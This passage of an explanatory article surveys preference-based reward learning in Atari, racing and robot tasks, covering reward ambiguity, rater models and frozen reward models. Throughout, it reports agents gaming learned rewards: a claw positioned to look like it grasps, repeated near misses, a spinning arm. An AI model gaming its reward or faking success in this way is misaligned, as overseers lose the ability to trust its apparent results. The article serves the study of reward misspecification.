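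Much of the rest stayed the same, including the 25-step clips and the 10 per cent allowance for random answers. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it slowed the updates and was no better than random sampling for choosing questions. They tried budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. The largest amounted to about nine hours of rating at the speed they assumed, and covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. In most of the experiments a synthetic annotator gave the answers. When people did the rating, they labelled new clips only about every six hours, and the agent played roughly 1.2 million steps in between.

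The study used nine games: six from the earlier work, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent must explore a great deal before it finds any reward. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and without them the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

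The table compares the tester's average score with those of two agents that had the demonstrations. One learned its reward from synthetic comparisons, including extra pairs in which a program automatically marked the tester's play as better than the agent's early play. The other trained on the game's score.

| Game | Tester | Learned reward | Game score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
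| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the learned reward gave worse results than training on the score in seven games. Part of the gap in Seaquest arose because the researchers had replaced the end of the game with a penalty. The penalty was too small to outweigh the points from staying down and shooting, so the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in Pong and Enduro, although the table also shows the agent ahead of the tester in Breakout, where they considered the demonstrations poor.

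Human raters did about as well as the synthetic annotator in most games. They did better only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because they rewarded things that the score did not. The raters were wrong 5 to 10 per cent of the time. The formula allowed for a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, but half of random answers will be right, so it allowed for only about 5 per cent wrong answers, which was slightly too low.

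### Enduro, a race that went better

Enduro is an Atari driving game in which the player tries to overtake other cars. Its score fits that aim much better than the CoastRunners score fits the aim of finishing a race. The player earns points in proportion to the car's speed, and crashes set the player back.

The difficulty in Enduro was exploration. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes another car, so A3C, the algorithm behind the 2017 Atari agents, struggled even when it trained on the real score. Synthetic comparisons didn't help, since they add no information beyond the score. Ibarz and colleagues later reported that the 2017 method scored 0 in Enduro with either 3,300 or 5,500 synthetic comparisons.

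The agent did much better when it learned from human raters. Their instructions were to favour passing as many cars as possible and not being passed, but in practice they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which amounted to a shaping reward. The agent outscored A3C trained on the real score and came close to DQN, an early value-based algorithm. Shaping is a plausible explanation, but it rests on one run, and nobody checked that the raters' shaping was of the safe, potential-based kind.

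Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent to keep level with the other cars. The game's score could not teach this, because an agent earns more by speeding ahead. The researchers rated the clips, preferring those in which the car neither passed others nor fell behind. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of the episode. But changes in the background confused it, so it had not fully learned to distinguish the traffic from the scenery. The researchers provide a video and a description as evidence, but no measure of how often the agent succeeded.

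In 2018, the value-based agent solved the exploration problem without human shaping. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, it scored 1,600 after 6,800 comparisons and 1,400 after 3,400. The previous year's zero scores therefore probably came more from the learning algorithm than from the learned reward. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the tester averaged only 641 points over five episodes, and an agent that kept imitating this play had trouble improving on it. The Enduro score rose when the researchers phased out the imitation during training, though the result is superhuman only relative to that tester.

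The reward model for Enduro may have predicted the comparisons well, even though its loss was more than four times the lower bound, apparently the worst ratio of the nine games. The lower bound depends on the number of ties, because even the best prediction for a tie, 50 per cent each way, gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. In Enduro the score rises almost continuously, so two nearly identical clips may differ by a single point, and the synthetic annotator then marks one as better instead of recording a tie. If only 5 per cent of pairs were ties, for example, the lower bound would be about 0.035, and four times that is 0.14, still far below the 0.69 per comparison that guessing gives. The allowance for random answers also raises the ratio, since it adds at least 0.05 to the loss whenever there is a clear winner.

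Ibarz and colleagues explain that the model learned to detect important events, such as crashes, but not the tiny differences between similar clips. Its predictions tracked the game score closely, especially when summed over 1,000 steps instead of 25, and this held for both human and synthetic comparisons. The reward used to train a policy must penalise crashes, but it doesn't need to capture a one-point difference between two nearly identical stretches of driving.

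Much of the success in Enduro depended on having a good score, so comparisons might not have fixed the boat race. A synthetic annotator that compared clips by their CoastRunners score would teach the reward model to favour the lagoon. Human raters could do better, but only if the clips showed them the problem. In a 1.7-second clip, a boat that knocks over a target may look better than one on an empty stretch of water, and the rater would not see that the first boat was going in circles. The instructions would have to mention progress around the course, and the clips might have to be longer.

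### Preference learning in games in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 recipe is still standard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, report that most methods follow it closely and add ways to use fewer comparisons or train the policy better. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) also describes the typical procedure as updating the reward model and the policy in turn. In simulated control tasks, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) keeps the ensemble of three, but it samples 100,000 comparisons, which is practical only because a program answers them.

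Muslimani and colleagues tested the standard loss in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They kept a hand-written reward formula and learned only some of its weights, rather than training a network to judge pixels. To teach fast driving, they learned the weight on progress along the track from 1,429 pairs of drives by the game's built-in drivers, always preferring the drive with the shorter lap time. They then trained new agents with the resulting formula.

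The standard cross-entropy loss gave progress a weight of 0.5, half its value in the hand-designed reward. Agents trained with it averaged 277.7 seconds for their fastest lap, slightly slower than the 276.0 seconds under the hand-designed reward, and left more laps unfinished. The weight was low because the formula could not fit one group of comparisons. In a simplified example, suppose that only progress counts and that one car in each pair is always ahead by one unit. If the labels favour the car with more progress in nine pairs out of ten, cross-entropy gives progress a weight of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If they favour it in only six out of ten, the weight falls to about 0.4, even though progress is still the best guide available.

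The alternative loss, Soft-TAC, levels off when a prediction is badly wrong, so comparisons that the formula cannot fit have little influence. It gave progress a weight of 7.0, cut the average fastest lap to 270.7 seconds, and reduced the average number of incomplete laps from 11.0 to 1.2. The published formula for the cross-entropy baseline omits the 2017 allowance for random answers. That allowance also limits the influence of badly wrong predictions, so the baseline might have done better with it.

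The same team used 118 comparisons to teach aggressive and timid driving. The aggressive agents collided and left the track far more often than the timid ones, and they finished in better positions. The team derived these labels from measured behaviour such as collisions, so the Gran Turismo experiments are weak evidence of how well the method copes with human judgement. Their test in Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, is more informative because one person compared the clips, 148 pairs in all. Agents trained on the learned weights landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that could be chance. Agents landed there 20 per cent of the time with weights that specialists tuned by hand without the team's alignment score, and 100 per cent of the time with the game's own reward.

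Other researchers have changed who gives the feedback or what form it takes. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people give numerical ratings while the agent plays. The method converts these into comparisons and trains a separate reward model for each person. The models then vote on which clip is better, so one unusual rater has less influence. *VLM-AR3L* replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text. It compares single images because such models are still less reliable with video, but this loses the context that made clips more useful than frames in 2017. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to rank whole agents and decide which human-readable reward program to keep.

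Preference learning appeals to game studios largely because it lets designers ask for behaviour that is hard to write as a formula. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) makes this case, although its own system uses a language model to adjust the weights of a reward for car racing. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) starts with an agent trained on a large amount of human play, then uses preferences to steer it towards particular behaviour. The paper says that continually collecting new play for raters is slow because many modern games must run in real time to produce images. It used synthetic preferences, but says most games would probably need feedback from a real designer.

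## Why learned reward features differ from what raters meant

In the 2018 Atari experiments, most agents scored lower when trained on a learned reward than when trained on the game's own score. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons. The reward model may fit the comparisons badly, or the policy may fail to maximise the learned reward. If people did the rating, they will have made some mistakes, and they may also have wanted something other than a high score. A synthetic annotator normally removes the two human causes, which is why the researchers ran experiments with both human and synthetic annotators. But even a reward model that fits entirely correct labels can reward the wrong thing, because many different reward functions can fit the same labels.

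### Order without size

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. An annotator that goes by points gives the same label to a pair of clips worth 10 and 11 points as to a pair worth 10 and 100. Ibarz and colleagues note that a reward model can learn how much the gaps differ only if it happens to receive other pairs that link these clips through intermediate rewards.

Short clips make such links rare. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers to bring to the surface. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bringing up the divers is worth ten fish and that nobody can shoot more than three fish in a 1.7-second clip. A synthetic annotator will prefer the rescue in every pair, so a reward model that values it at only four fish still predicts every label correctly. If the trip takes as long as shooting five fish, it earns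 more points in the game than staying down, but less learned reward. Human raters can indicate the size of a difference in reward by how consistently they choose, but a synthetic annotator is always consistent.

The real Seaquest agent never surfaced either, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the hidden game endings and the small penalty that replaced them. They add that the comparisons failed to capture how much more the divers were worth than the fish. They report no run that restores the endings and keeps the learned reward, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed to the agent's low score.

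Knowing how large the rewards are does not always help. Christiano and colleagues (2017) tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse in the simulated robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale. In Atari, neither method was consistently better. But the Atari test is weak evidence about the value of knowing reward size, because the researchers clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, as is usual. Their agents trained on the game's own score therefore couldn't distinguish 10 points from 100 either.

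Coarse rewards can also be good enough. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human comparisons did not distinguish between the agent covering one tile and covering two within a clip, but its totals over 1,000 steps still tracked the score well.

### What the raters rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward learned from people against the game score and found that the two did not correspond in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

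In Breakout and Pong, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. An agent trained on such a reward can benefit from letting the ball drop, because the restart offers an easy hit. The raters may only have been following instructions. The 2017 guide for Breakout puts hitting the ball with the paddle first, ahead of breaking blocks, although the guide for Pong mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from going past one's own paddle. The raters in both studies were also told to judge only what they could see in the clip, and a 1.7-second clip often shows little except a hit or a miss.

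In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death. The agent trained on these judgements became passive. Most human players would agree with the raters that dying is bad, but they would also consider standing around a poor way to play a game about exploring a temple.

The reward models seem to have learned what the raters favoured, so these cases are hard to call failures of learning. But the raters presumably didn't want an agent that drops the ball on purpose or refuses to move, so a difference between their intent and the game's score doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Each judgement was reasonable for one clip, and the problem came from adding thousands of them into a total and maximising it. Showing the raters the finished agent and asking whether they approve would be a fairer test than the score.

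Raters tried to guide the agent in games that need a lot of exploration, where people might be expected to do better than a program because they can encourage an agent that is heading the right way. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but this led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something pointless. The cause is probably the same as for the bicycle that rode in circles. The reward model receives only four frames at a time, so it has no record of whether the agent has already been down a corridor, and it may reward every approach again.

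Guidance of this kind has worked elsewhere. In Enduro, raters rewarded progress towards passing a car, which probably helped. In a walking task with a simulated robot called Ant, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the agent did significantly better than with synthetic comparisons. The task's hand-written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the raters' preferences. A robot has to stay upright to walk, whereas an agent can keep approaching the same door without ever going through it.

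Raters also make mistakes, in 5 to 10 per cent of the 2018 labels. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect by adding errors to the synthetic annotator's labels at various rates. Errors at the human rate made little difference in most games but hurt performance badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare there that most pairs of clips are ties, so few labels carry any information and a few wrong ones probably matter a lot. The researchers attribute the poor human result in that game partly to these errors and partly to the raters' dislike of death. These causes are hard to separate because the researchers don't explain how they counted a mistake. If they judged labels by the game's score, a rater who deliberately marked down a death would have counted as wrong.

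### Many rewards, one set of answers

Suppose the raters never slipped and compared every possible pair of clips. More than one reward function would still fit their answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe such a reward as partially identifiable, and they work out when the ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ stand for all the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ stand for whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. With $R^{*}$ as the true reward, the data are sufficient if, for every candidate $R'$,

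$$f(R')=f(R^{*})\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R')=g(R^{*}).$$

Any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same policy. Doubling every reward meets this requirement, as does adding a potential-based shaping reward, because neither changes which policy is best.

When annotators only rank races from worst to best, a reward learned from their rankings can favour the wrong choice. For example, a driver might choose between a safe line worth 11 points and a gap that yields 100 points half the time and 10 otherwise. The gap is the better choice because its true score averages 55. A learned reward that assigns 1, 3 and 4 points to the outcomes worth 10, 11 and 100 keeps them in the right order, but the gap now averages 2.5 and the safe line is worth 3. If nothing in the game depended on chance, the right order would be enough, because the best possible race would still have the highest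 reward.

Whether ambiguity is harmless also depends on the game. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward can assign any value to moves that the game makes impossible without changing the best policy. A racing reward might assign a huge value to driving through a wall, and no rater would see a clip that exposed it. This is harmless unless someone reuses the reward model in a version of the game where a bug lets cars drive through walls.

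Adding a second source of information can narrow the range of reward functions that fit the data, which is one argument for combining comparisons with demonstrations, as the 2018 Atari study did. But in real experiments, a few thousand comparisons of similar-looking play leave far more reward functions possible than unlimited data would in theory.

### Speed and progress

A small invented example shows how. Describe each step of a race by the car's speed and its progress around the track, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the reward model be

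$$r = w_s\times\text{speed}+w_p\times\text{progress}.$$

The raters care only about progress, but in every clip they see, the cars drive along the track in the right direction, so speed and progress are equal. The formula then reduces to $(w_s+w_p)$ times the speed, and the labels can determine only the sum of the two weights, which we will suppose is 1. More generally, comparisons can identify only those combinations of weights that change the difference in reward between the options, as Liu, Shi and Sun state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

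The labels don't determine how the weight is split between the two features, so something else must. Both Atari studies used a standard penalty on the squares of a network's weights to discourage overfitting. Here that penalty is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ if the weights are equal and 1 if all the weight is on progress, so the fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

A policy trained on this reward earns 0.4 per step by racing at 0.4 on both measures, but 0.5 by circling in an open area at a speed of 1.0 with no progress. Circling therefore earns more until the agent can race faster than 0.5, and an agent that spends its time circling may never get the practice it needs to race that fast.

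Testing the reward model on held-back clips would not reveal the fault. Speed and progress are equal in those clips too, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict them equally well, even if all the weight is on speed. More clips of ordinary racing wouldn't help either. A clip of a circling car would, but how much depends on what the rater compares it with. If the rater prefers racing at 0.4 to circling at 1.0, the weight on speed must be below 0.4. It could still be 0.35, and then circling at 1.0 would score higher than racing at 0.3. If the rater judges a circling car and a parked one to be equally good, the weight on speed must be zero.

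*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and compares it with the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of getting the coin. CoinRun's reward was correct, but in the racing example the reward itself is wrong, and an agent that can't race faster than 0.5 maximises it by driving in circles.

The effect can be large. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained an expert on each task's true reward, then added varying amounts of random action to its behaviour to produce examples ranging from good to very poor. A program labelled 52,326 pairs of these examples according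 to the true reward. The researchers fitted a reward model to the labels and trained new policies on it for a million steps, with three runs per task. The table compares these policies with ones trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
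| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Too little training does not explain why the policies trained on the reward model failed. In all three tasks, the model gave them a higher total reward than it gave the far more successful policies trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the reward model had learned a small positive weight on joint speed. This weight had little effect on the reward for behaviour in the data but a large effect once the policy began spinning the arm. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, performance in Reacher improved drastically.

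Removing inputs did not help with the feeding task, because the problem came from an input that the task needs. In nearly all the data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to give more reward for a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, whereas the true reward depends on the distance. The two agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face. Past the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

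Almost nothing Tien and colleagues tried did much to improve performance on the itch-scratching task, including more data, larger reward models and error-free labels. Performance improved sharply only when they added an input that recorded directly whether the robot had scratched. The true reward depends on several conditions at once, such as touching the right spot with no more than a certain force. Tien and colleagues suspect that simple correlations involving a few variables were easier for the network to learn.

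Tien and colleagues also tested several kinds of imperfect rater, including one that gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and one that skipped pairs in which both examples were poor. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation data sometimes produced worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5 per cent accuracy. In the Atari experiments, errors mattered little outside Montezuma's Revenge, but the raters there kept labelling the policy's behaviour during training, which gave them a chance to notice failures such as a spinning arm. Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy.

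### Looking inside a reward model

If test accuracy can't expose the wrong features, a designer might examine directly what the network responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this for small grid worlds and two Atari games in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained their reward models to predict the true reward at each step of an expert policy's play, which is easier than learning from preferences. Any odd behaviour they found therefore came from the data and the network, not from comparisons or human raters.

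In the first grid world, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, which appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to measure how much the predicted reward changes when each pixel changes slightly. Calculating the true reward requires the picture before the move, to see where the goal is, and the picture after it, to see whether the agent is there. The learned reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. They guessed that the network had learned to output 1 if no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. This shortcut works in the original game because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it.

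They tested the guess on images that the game would never produce. When they deleted the goal, the network output about 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals on the board, it output about 0 when the agent covered one of them, and with many goals it output a large negative number.

In a new game with two goals, policies trained on the faulty learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The learned reward for reaching a goal was about 0 when it should have been 1, but every other position earned slightly less than 0, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The researchers describe a change that would make the learned reward fail, which is to add an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

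For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring the ball had the largest effect in Breakout, while blurring the score display had the largest effect in Seaquest. The games differ because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same moment as it gives the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in some pixels. Breakout updates the display one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

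The two preference-learning studies blacked out the score because the reward model could have used it as a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues also covered the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro for the same reason.

Reliance on the score turned out to matter less than one might expect. When the researchers removed the display after fitting the reward model, its predictions in Seaquest became very noisy, and the return of a policy trained on them fell from 712 to 540. But removing the display also cost the policy trained on the true reward almost half its return, which fell from 1,746 to 934. The display was evidently useful to the policy itself, or the runs varied a lot. (These figures also show that agents can do poorly in Seaquest with a perfectly correct reward, which is another reason not to blame comparisons for the whole of the 2018 result.)

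Saliency maps raise many false alarms because they show that a reward has changed, even when the change doesn't affect the best policy. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addresses part of this problem by converting a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before displaying it. The simplified version was often much easier to understand. Even so, a designer has to think of the right test. For example, nobody would have checked how the grid-world reward behaves when the goal is missing unless they already suspected the shortcut.

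### What raters and reward models cannot see

Raters can only reward what they see on the screen. When OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot claw to grasp objects, people judged its success from a single camera view. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping. To fix this, the team added visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. Dharna and colleagues retell the case from OpenAI's 2017 blog post, which doesn't report how often the agent faked a grasp or how well it could grasp after the fix.

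The raters' answers were reasonable given what they saw, and the reward model may have learned them accurately. More comparisons from the same camera would only have strengthened the error. The claw case differs from the speed-and-progress example, where one well-chosen comparison would have been enough.

Christiano and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem in their robot tasks. The standard rewards for these tasks penalise using a lot of force at the joints. Raters can't see force in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty from the true reward rather than expect people to teach it. This made the experiment fair, but a designer who needs a robot to move gently can't ignore force.

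Raters of game clips also miss information, mainly because the clips are short. The 2017 contractors had to ignore whatever came before a clip, and if a character was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat it as average play. This keeps the blame for a death on the clip that shows it, but it also means that raters judge any plan longer than two seconds only in pieces.

Sometimes the reward model has less information than the rater. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues based the labels on the full scene but left the food out of the reward model's inputs, which still included the spoon's position. The robot then brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent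 of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without the information that the reward model needed to judge it. It may therefore be worthwhile to give the reward model inputs that the policy lacks, although the Reacher results indicate that irrelevant inputs can do harm.

### When people don't choose as the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula, as both Atari studies used it, assumes that a rater adds up the reward within each clip and tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls this sum the partial return and argues that people judge differently. One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip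 has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the play in a clip falls short of the best possible play. Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the return that perfect play would earn from situation $s$ onwards. In a game without chance, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V^{*}(s_{\text{start}})-\Bigl(\sum_t r_t+V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr).$$

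Regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. The same formula as before then gives the probability of choosing clip A from the regret of B minus the regret of A.

The two accounts differ most in games where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or a race against the clock. Suppose a car six steps from the finish loses 1 point per step until it arrives. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps farther away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that raters will split evenly. The regret of the first clip is $-6-(-2-4)=0$, and the regret of the second is $-6-(-2-8)=4$, so the regret formula predicts that 98 per cent of raters will choose the first.

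Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Policies trained on rewards learned through the regret formula also tended to do better. They also proved that unlimited comparisons made according to regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Partial return lacks this guarantee in several cases, including when the rater never makes a random choice, as with a synthetic annotator that always picks the higher score.

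*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the training assumes they choose by partial return. The reward model then learns something close to the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the race against the clock, a step forward would get 0 and a step back −2, where the true reward is −1 for both. These learned values equal the true reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with $V^{*}$ as the potential, so a perfectly learned advantage leads to the same best policy and may even be easier to learn from.

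Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the learned reward. Suppose a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. If three-quarters of the steps in the labelled clips went backwards, the average advantage would be −1.5, and shifting the rewards to an average of zero would give +1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. Each round trip would then earn 1 point, so an agent that could go back and forth for ever would have no reason to finish. The Atari studies normalised their rewards to an average of zero, but they avoided this problem by hiding the ends of games.

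Regret is also an imperfect account of human choice, because it assumes that raters can recognise good play, which is doubtful for contractors who had played an Atari game for five minutes. It also makes training harder, because the algorithm has to re-estimate what perfect play would earn every time the reward model changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler and much research builds on it. The paper examines whether designers can influence raters to choose in the way the algorithm assumes.

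The 2017 instructions took a similar approach, telling contractors to judge only the events they witnessed. A rater who obeys would prefer the car that is about to crash. This is the right answer, however perverse it looks, for a method that assumes raters judge by partial return. The reward model will learn from other clips that the crash is bad, and the learning algorithm will then learn that driving at the wall leads to it. A rater who anticipates the crash judges more sensibly who is driving better, but the reward model may then penalise the agent twice for the crash.

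## What happens when a policy trains against a fixed reward model

A frozen reward model receives no new labels while a policy trains against it, so any errors it starts with remain. Designers have good reasons to freeze one, since raters cost money and a finished reward model could in principle train a second agent with a better learning algorithm or a different network. Researchers have tested the effects of freezing the reward model in Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

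### How the policy leaves the labelled play

Suppose a reward model is accurate on the clips that raters compared. At first, the policy plays much like the agent in those clips, so a higher predicted reward usually means better play.

Training then makes the policy repeat whatever earned more predicted reward. The predicted reward is the true reward plus the reward gap, and the learning algorithm receives only the sum. The policy can raise the sum by playing better or by finding play that the model overrates. It can find overrated play even if the model's errors are not biased upwards. For example, suppose 1,000 unfamiliar ways of playing are equally good, and the model's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The one with the highest predicted reward will typically be overrated by about 3 points, and training will favour it.

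As the policy adopts play that the reward model overrates, it spends less time in situations that resemble the labelled clips and more in situations where the labels constrain the model's predictions least. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which sets out a research programme for learned rewards, notes that typical neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the predicted reward can grow without limit for extreme inputs. The spinning robot arm in the experiments by Tien and colleagues is an example. Atari pixel values have a fixed range, so exploits in Atari games take other forms.

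Raters could mark the odd behaviour down if they were still comparing clips, but with a frozen reward model nobody does, and further training reinforces it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes distribution shift as a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. A policy that has gone wrong can sometimes recover through more training, but only if the reward model still works.

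### Labels only from the start of training

Christiano and colleagues tested part of this process in 2017 by collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. A synthetic annotator supplied the labels, and the Atari results are averages of three runs per game. The researchers say they generally used 5,500 labels in these tests, but an appendix lists 5,000 for a condition called "pretraining", which is presumably this one. The agents had about as many labels as usual, and the labels matched the game's score, so the main difference was which play the labels covered.

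Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained against a fixed reward model did poorly. They explain that the situations an agent visits change during training, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots over and over.

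Untrained Pong agents lose nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. From such clips, a reward model can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. The resulting policy volleys endlessly, which keeps the score level and still does better than an agent that misses every ball and loses 21–0. The early labels seem to have taught the agent to defend but gave it no reason to try to score.

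Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback during training, not just before it. The test supports this fairly well because it changed little except the timing of the labels. But they write only that the volleys happened "sometimes", and three runs per game are too few to show how often.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether labels from the whole of training would solve the problem in their nine Atari games. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run with the full 6,800 labels and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

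The new agents did not do significantly better than agents with online feedback in any game. Their task should have been easier, because they received a finished reward from the first step, whereas the original agents had to learn while their reward kept changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

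The failures are more striking because choosing the best run should have favoured the frozen models. Rater error is also an unlikely cause, since each setting with human raters had only one run, so a "best" run must have used synthetic labels. However, the published curves show a single run for each of the three games, so they show the collapse but not how much its timing or size varied.

The new agents presumably had the tester's demonstrations too, because all three games are hard to explore and without demonstrations the agents would have had little score to lose. Enduro was not among the failures, perhaps because it awards points almost continuously, which leaves fewer isolated events for an agent to exploit.

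The researchers published videos of the exploits. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that accompanies the post by Krakovna and colleagues, describes what the agents had learned to exploit:

| Game | What the frozen model wrongly rewarded |
|---|---|
| Hero | Actions that seem to lead to shooting a spider but barely miss it |
| Montezuma's Revenge | An action that seems to lead to grabbing a key but doesn't |
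| Private Eye | Actions that seem to lead to capturing a suspect but don't |

In each game, the model rewarded the agent for nearly succeeding. The list also includes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained to tell pictures of success from other pictures. The robot moved its arm in an odd way that made the classifier completely confident of success, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data included no failures of that kind.

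### Rewards that come a moment too early

Ibarz and colleagues trace the exploits to imprecisely timed rewards. Comparisons don't show which step of a clip earned the reward. If one event nearly always follows another within a second, the reward model can divide the reward between them in many ways and still predict the labels.

Here is an invented example. Grabbing a key is worth 1 point, and in the labelled play every jump at the key ends with the agent grabbing it a few steps later. The model gives 0.3 points for the jump and 0.7 for the grab. This is the right total for ordinary play. But the key disappears once the agent has it, whereas a jump that falls short can be repeated. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that jumps short every 20 steps earns

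$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.99^{20}}\approx 1.6$$

points. This is more than the 1 point for taking the key, leaving aside whatever the key unlocks. The loop pays better as long as the model gives the jump more than about 0.18 points.

As in the CoastRunners lagoon, the agent accumulated reward by repeating a behaviour, but the reward came from a different source. The CoastRunners boat collected points that the game awarded. Montezuma's Revenge gives no points for missing a key, so the reward for near misses existed only in the learned model.

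Timing errors are hard to spot in advance. In the invented example, the jump and the grab occur together in the labelled play, so an error in dividing the reward between them cancels out over a long stretch. When a new agent does one without the other, the error no longer cancels out.

Rewarding behaviour that comes before success can also be useful. In the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the method gives positive reward to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. This helps an agent learn to succeed, but the agent can exploit it once it can repeat the early behaviour without succeeding.

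New comparisons can close the loophole. Suppose a synthetic annotator compares a clip of a short jump with a clip of the agent standing still. Neither clip contains any points, so the annotator records a tie. To fit the tie, training has to bring the reward for the short jump closer to the reward for standing still. An agent that keeps jumping short will produce plenty of short-jump clips for these comparisons.

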